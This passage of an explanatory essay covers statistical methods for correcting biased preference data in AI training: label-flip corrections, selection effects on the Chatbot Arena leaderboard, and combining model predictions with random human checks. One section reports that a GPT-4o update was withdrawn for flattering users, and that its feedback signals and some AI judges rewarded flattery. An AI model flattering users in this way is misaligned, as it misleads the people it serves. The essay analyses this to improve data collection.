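| Flip rate | 1 − 2ε | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 123 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 156 |
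| 20% | 0.6 | 278 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Correcting for flipped labels gives a wrong estimate if the assumed flip rate is wrong. Suppose 80% of people prefer A and 20% of labels flip, so that A wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. Using the right rate recovers the 80%, but assuming 10% gives 72.5% and assuming 30% gives 95%. A more conservative loss averages the two labels' losses, with weights 1 − ε and ε, instead of subtracting one from the other. This keeps the model from becoming overconfident in any single label, but it lowers the estimate here to 61%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 68%.

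*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the rate of flipped labels at 5% to 20% for most real annotation. The rate for a particular dataset is hard to find because people's choices vary even without mistakes. If InstructGPT's contractors had all shared the same preferences and flipped labels independently, their 27% rate of disagreement would imply a flip rate of about 16%. That calculation counts every difference in taste as an error, so a developer who used it would train a model that is too confident in the majority's view. To measure the rate properly, the developer needs comparisons where the intended answer is known.

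The correction can also make systematic errors worse. In the earlier example, 48% of people prefer the longer answer, but a tenth of annotators choose it without reading, so it wins 53% of comparisons. Correcting for a 10% rate of random flips raises this to 54%. Any assumed rate below one half increases the error, because the method always moves the result away from an even split, and the recorded majority is on the wrong side. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the flip rate varies from one comparison to the next. This is more realistic, but the developer has to estimate many unknown rates instead of one, usually from the same labels.

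### Battles that never took place

These methods all adjust records that have already been collected. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that Chatbot Arena's larger problem was how it selected its records. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They examined about two million votes and found that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. They counted 27 such versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025.

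Reporting only the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same model on LMArena, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. With a margin of error of about 20 points, the standard error is about 10, and the best of ten identical copies would on average score about 15 points too high.

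The size of the advantage in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated versions arbitrarily. It estimates the inflation at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks as new votes arrive. It also argues that a benchmark is meant to find a company's best model. This is fair when the versions really differ, but a version can also do well by appealing to Arena voters in particular. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply had ignored the issue of choosing among private scores.

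Unequal sampling is a separate complaint. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because users prefer them. Unequal sampling alone doesn't necessarily bias the scores. It mainly widens the margin of error for models with fewer battles, and Li and colleagues mention that the Arena reweights battles to account for the different sampling rates.

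Reweighting can't make up for battles that never happened. Singh and colleagues report that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models while the prompts kept changing, with such shifts as non-English prompts growing from 24% to 44% of the total in under two years. In their simulation, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on another. If the site retires D before the second kind becomes common, D's record consists mostly of losses. Retiring D halfway through changed the rank of all four simulated models. A style term doesn't fix this, because the missing data are D's results on the new prompts.

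Outsiders couldn't correct for the private tests either, since the unpublished scores were not in the public data. The operators do have those records. They promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, to label its score provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Nobody used the new votes to choose the winner, so scores based only on them would be free of the selection effect, but gathering new votes is a change in data collection rather than a better analysis of the old ones.

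### Flattery in GPT-4o

None of the conditions for a correction held for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data recorded whether users liked an answer, but not whether it flattered them. A good answer and an agreeable one can both earn a thumbs-up, so OpenAI could not tell the two apart from the clicks alone. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

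The trial with a small group of users was not an independent check, because it relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are likely to favour flattery in the same way as the training signal. Only some expert testers gave a warning, saying that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Three days after the release began, it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

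OpenAI then changed both its signals and its testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily, but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction. In its fuller account, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try new models early. It also committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

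With a sycophancy test, a developer could score old answers for flattery and add that score to the reward model as a separate term, much as the Arena did with emotional tone. But it would be hard to find a standard for how much flattery to remove. When Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people pairs of answers that differed in flattery, people chose the flattering answer about half the time, and language model judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Matching the reward to either group's choices would leave a lot of flattery in place. OpenAI instead took its standard from its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy whether or not users like it.

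## Combining new and existing data, and deciding which to change

A developer who finds a bias in old feedback can still use that feedback by combining it with new data. The developer can fit a model to the old data, use it to predict what people would say about every case, and collect new feedback on a small random sample of cases to estimate how far off the predictions are. The developer then has to decide how much new data to collect.

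### Predict every case, then check a few

Suppose a chatbot developer has 100,000 votes from users who chose to compare a long and a short answer to their own prompts. The developer trains a reward model on these votes and applies it to 10,000 prompts drawn at random from last month's use. The model predicts that the long answer wins on 7,800 prompts (78%). The developer picks 400 of the 10,000 prompts at random and pays randomly chosen users to compare the two answers to each.

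The model is wrong about 36 of the 400 cases. In 24 of them it predicted a win for the long answer but the user chose the short one, and in the other 12 the reverse happened. The average error is therefore (12 − 24)/400, or −3 points, and the corrected estimate is 75%.

The predictions cover the whole pool, so the only sampling noise comes from the errors. These have a variance of about 0.09, which gives a standard error of

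$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{400}}=0.015$$

or 1.5 points. The 400 answers on their own have a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 and a standard error of 2.2 points. Without the old votes, the developer would need about 830 new answers to do as well.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call this approach design-based supervised learning. They developed it for social scientists who have a language model label thousands of documents and then run a regression on the labels. Each case gets a corrected value:

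$$\tilde{y}_i=\hat{g}_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i-\hat{g}_i)$$

Here *ĝ* is the prediction, *y* is the true answer, *R* is 1 if someone checked the case and 0 if not, and π is the known chance of a check. In the example π is 0.04, so each error found counts 25 times. A checked prompt on which the model wrongly predicted a win for the long answer gets a value of 1 − 25 = −24. That value is meaningless for a single prompt, but the 10,000 values add up to 7,800 − 300 = 7,500, or 75%.

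Dividing by π, an item's chance of being checked, works as it does in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, so the corrected values are right on average however bad the model is. The developer only has to know π for each item and keep it above zero. A model must not be corrected with the labels it was trained on, or its errors will look too small. Egami and colleagues therefore split their labels into five parts and use each part to correct a model trained on the other four.

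Prediction-powered inference, which other statisticians published in the same year, works in nearly the same way. A later version multiplies the predictions by a weight λ, as Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*:

$$\text{estimate}=\lambda\times(\text{average prediction})+\text{average of }(y-\lambda\hat{g})\text{ over the checked cases}$$

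The weight λ protects against a useless model. If the predictions in the example were coin tosses, the plain correction would have a standard error of 3.3 points. Setting λ to zero ignores the model and brings the standard error back down to 2.2 points. Researchers can estimate the best weight roughly from the data.

Disagreement between people limits how many labels even a perfect model of the population can save. If a share *p* of people choose the long answer, two people disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of one person's choice is half that. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors disagreed on 27% of comparisons. At that rate, a model's errors have a variance of at least 0.135, and 400 checks are worth at most about 560 ordinary labels. The variance of 0.09 in the example is possible only if people disagree on at most 18% of comparisons.

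Survey statisticians call such methods model-assisted. In *Which Sample Survey Strategy?*, Chambers (2003) raises the familiar objection that their guarantee applies across repeated samples, not to the particular sample collected, and judges the model-based approach the best compromise between precision and robustness. But that comparison assumes that the statistician controls who enters the sample. Chambers notes that this is not always true, and it is not true when people volunteer their votes.

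### Results on 18 tasks

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 sets of documents that people had already labelled. In 17 of them, they estimated how common each category was, using labels from the language model Flan-UL2 and 100 expert labels. The table shows four of these tasks, with typical errors in percentage points. The last two columns show how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true share.

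| Task, and accuracy of the model's labels | Error: model's labels only | Error: expert labels only | Error: combined | Interval right: model's labels only | Interval right: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1% | 96% |
| Emotion, 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 67% | 94% |
| Toxicity, 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0% | 95% |
| Hate speech, 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 17% | 94% |

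The combined estimates had almost no bias, and their intervals were about as reliable as they should be. Precision improved modestly for misinformation, where 100 expert labels plus the model's labels gave about the same precision as 135 expert labels alone. For toxicity, the model's labels added almost nothing.

The eighteenth task was a regression relating the topic of 10,000 bills in the US Congress to traits of the legislators who proposed them. The combined method had 14% less error than expert labels alone, and 31% less when GPT-3 saw five examples before labelling. A model trained on the expert labels and then used without correction had even smaller errors, but its confidence intervals were unreliable. Egami and colleagues accept that someone who cares only about typical error may prefer the uncorrected model.

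### When new data beat old

For emotion, the model's labels alone had the smallest error, although they were biased by 2 points. A small bias can do less harm than the noise in 100 labels. The usual measure of accuracy adds the two together:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{variance}+\text{bias}^2$$

With unlimited old data the variance disappears and the error is *b*², where *b* is the bias that remains after every available correction. A fresh random sample of *n* answers has no bias and a variance of σ²/*n*. The fresh sample is therefore better when

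$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}<b^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>\frac{\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

In the example σ² is 0.1875 and *b* is 0.03, so about 208 random comparisons beat any number of biased votes.

| Remaining bias in the old data | Random comparisons needed to beat them |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,875 |
| 2 points | 469 |
| 3 points | 208 |
| 5 points | 75 |
| 10 points | 19 |

A developer who has already reduced the bias to one point by reweighting would need nearly 2,000 new comparisons to improve on the old data, so refining the estimator may be the better use of money. If the bias is ten points, one annotator can collect enough new comparisons in an afternoon.

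These figures are for new data used alone. If the developer keeps the old votes as a source of predictions, the variance drops to 0.09 and the break-even point for a 3-point bias falls to 100 comparisons. Averaging the old and new estimates also helps. At 208 comparisons, each has a typical error of 3 points, and their mean has a typical error of 2.1.

Nobody knows the bias *b* in advance. With 208 checks, the estimate of *b* has a standard error of about 2 points, so a real 3-point bias will often look like chance. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 780 checks. A developer who has good reason to suspect a bias of this size should therefore apply the correction without waiting for the estimate to become statistically significant.

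### From averages to trained models

The guarantees of Egami and colleagues cover averages, regressions and similar summaries of a collection that is complete from the start. A reward model has to score responses outside any such collection. Several groups have nevertheless extended the method to training, using the fact that a training loss is itself an average:

$$\text{corrected loss}=\underbrace{\text{loss on all pairs, AI labels}}_{\text{cheap}}+\underbrace{\text{loss with human labels}-\text{loss with AI labels}}_{\text{on the pairs people judged}}$$

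In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied this to image generators trained by direct preference optimization. People had labelled a quarter of 5,000 image pairs, and a vision-language model from the Qwen family labelled the rest. The table gives an automatic score that predicts which images people like.

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
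| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The corrected mixture did about as well as four times as many human labels, while the uncorrected one gained little or nothing. One result doesn't fit the theory. Labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people on only about half the pairs, carried almost no information, so the corrected score should have matched that of the 1,250 human labels alone. It did for the larger generator (22.57), but the smaller one still scored 21.90. Some of the smaller generator's gain must therefore come from something else, such as chance. On a second dataset, 1,250 human labels were already nearly as good as 5,000, so there was little room for improvement.

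With language models, the responses people judged may also come from a different model than the ones the AI judged. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, therefore weight each human judgment by how much more likely its two responses were under the model that wrote the AI-labelled data. In a set of film review comparisons, they flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored the true labels on a fifth of the data. A model trained on the mixture beat the starting model 83.9% of the time without the correction and 93.3% with it, compared with 96.1% for a model trained only on true labels. The improvement is large, but the experiment tested only random flips, which favour neither answer, and not the harder case of a judge that favours long answers. The "human" labels in this task also came from GPT-4o-mini.

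Xu and colleagues prove that the double robustness of their win-rate estimator carries over to training, so the language model approaches the best one available to the training method as data accumulate. A developer who sampled the responses from its own model knows exactly how likely each one was, so one of the estimator's two components can be correct by design. But the guarantee includes a term that grows with the complexity of the models considered, and for a model with billions of parameters that term could be too large for the guarantee to be informative.

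The corrected loss is right on average only for the pairs in the pool, so a developer still has to check fresh random samples as training changes the responses.

The theory is more complete for leaderboards, which are closer to ordinary averages. Sargent and colleagues combine an AI judge's predictions with human votes on a site that chooses its comparisons adaptively, as Chatbot Arena does. In their main simulation, the site picked 10% of battles at random and the rest from the five leading models. They built 90% intervals for the gap between each pair of models. For the worst-estimated pair, the interval contained the truth 40% of the time when the analysis ignored the selection probabilities and 88% when it used them. Adding the judge's predictions kept coverage at 88% and cut the squared error by 36%. A standard prediction-powered method that ignored the selection probabilities did worst,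 and its intervals for one pair never contained the truth. The votes came from a reward model, so the size of the gain with human voters is still unknown.

### Six tests, in order

A developer can decide what to change by working through six steps. The order matters because a better estimator doesn't help if the data lack the information needed to answer the question.

1. Name the target, including whose preferences it concerns, over which prompts and responses, and whether it is a share, an average value or the behaviour of a trained model.
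2. Try to describe two populations that differ on the target but would produce the same data. If both are plausible, collect a different kind of data, defend an assumption that rules one out, or report a range.
3. Check overlap by counting the comparisons for every combination of features and people that the target depends on. Commission the missing ones.
4. Repeat some items to see whether people give the same answer twice.
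5. Randomise a small share of the collection, with known probabilities, and compare the results with the model's predictions.
6. If the data pass all of these, spend the remaining effort on the estimator.

Suppose the developer with 100,000 volunteered votes now has a budget for 2,000 new comparisons and wants to know whether to make answers longer. The target is the share of all users who, for last month's prompts, would prefer the long answer, with a separate figure for medical prompts. This target rules out using contractors for the random checks, because a correction based on their choices would pull the estimate towards what contractors like.

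The votes fail the second test because they would look the same if 78% of users preferred the long answer, or if 75% did and were about 18% more likely to vote than the others. Frauen and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI judge favours long responses and there are no human labels to compare it with. Here the random checks can show which explanation is right, so the developer sets aside 400 comparisons for them.

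The next issue is overlap between length and caution. Suppose that in 960 of 1,000 medical votes the long answer was also the more cautious one. Only the other 40 votes can distinguish a preference for length from a preference for caution, so the standard error is about 8 points. The developer commissions 600 new pairs in which the short answer is the cautious one, which reduces the standard error to 2 points.

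The developer uses another 100 comparisons to repeat questions. If users contradict themselves on 10% of medical prompts but 40% of greetings, the developer can let them answer that either greeting is fine. The random checks then show the 3-point error from the worked example. The correction is worth making because 400 checks are well past the break-even point.

The developer can use the remaining 900 comparisons on pairs where several reward models disagree, although active selection made each cycle about 20 times slower in one study. The selection rule should give every pair a known chance of being picked. After that, the remaining work is estimation, which still relies mainly on the old votes because new comparisons make up only about 2% of the final dataset.

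### What redesign costs

The price of new data depends on who judges and how small the bias is. Beating a 3-point bias takes 208 comparisons, which cost about $100 at 50 cents each. If each judgment needs a doctor and costs $20, the same comparisons cost about $4,200, and beating a 1-point bias costs $37,500.

New preference data typically take weeks to arrive, and that delay can matter more than the cost. OpenAI, for example, needed to deal with GPT-4o's flattery within days. In such an emergency, withdrawing the model or giving less weight to a suspect signal is the right response, even when new data would be the better permanent fix.

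Longer forms also tire people. Asking annotators what they would pay for the better answer added 6–10% to the time per comparison, and asking separately about accuracy, completeness and clarity would probably add more. Suppose the extra work leads annotators to choose at random in 15% of comparisons. A true preference of 75% would then appear as 71%, a larger error than the one the developer meant to remove.

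Changing the question also means that new results are no longer directly comparable with earlier ones. If the long answer won 75% of comparisons last year and wins 68% on a new form, the drop could be due to a change in tastes or to the form, since layout alone shifted labels by about seven points in Kern and colleagues' experiment. The developer can measure the form's effect by randomly assigning half the annotators to each form for a while. With 500 answers on each, the difference between forms has a standard error of 2.7 points, which is small enough to detect a seven-point shift but not a three-point one.

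Random collection also has a downside for users, since it sometimes shows them weak answers or calls an expensive model. Sargent and colleagues simulated a site whose models cost between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens, and used an AI judge to reduce the number of random battles without losing precision. A perfect judge cut spending by 53%, a middling one by 14% and a useless one by almost nothing. They also prove that the share of random battles can't shrink to zero, because if a site gradually stops comparing two models, no well-behaved estimator of their win rate can keep improving at the usual pace, even with the judge's help.

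People who ignore the invitation also weaken the guarantee. If the developer had to invite 500 users to get its 400 answers, the 100 who didn't reply could all prefer the long answer or all prefer the short one, so the true share could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. That range assumes the worst, but random selection alone can't narrow it.

Some data cannot be gathered again. Nobody can now find out how a new group of users would have reacted to the flattering version of GPT-4o before reading about it. A leaderboard can't collect votes on a model that its maker has shut down, and annotators can't repeat their first reaction to an answer. Developers should therefore keep old feedback even after they redesign data collection, along with a record of which answers people saw, how likely each pair was to appear, and what question people were answering.
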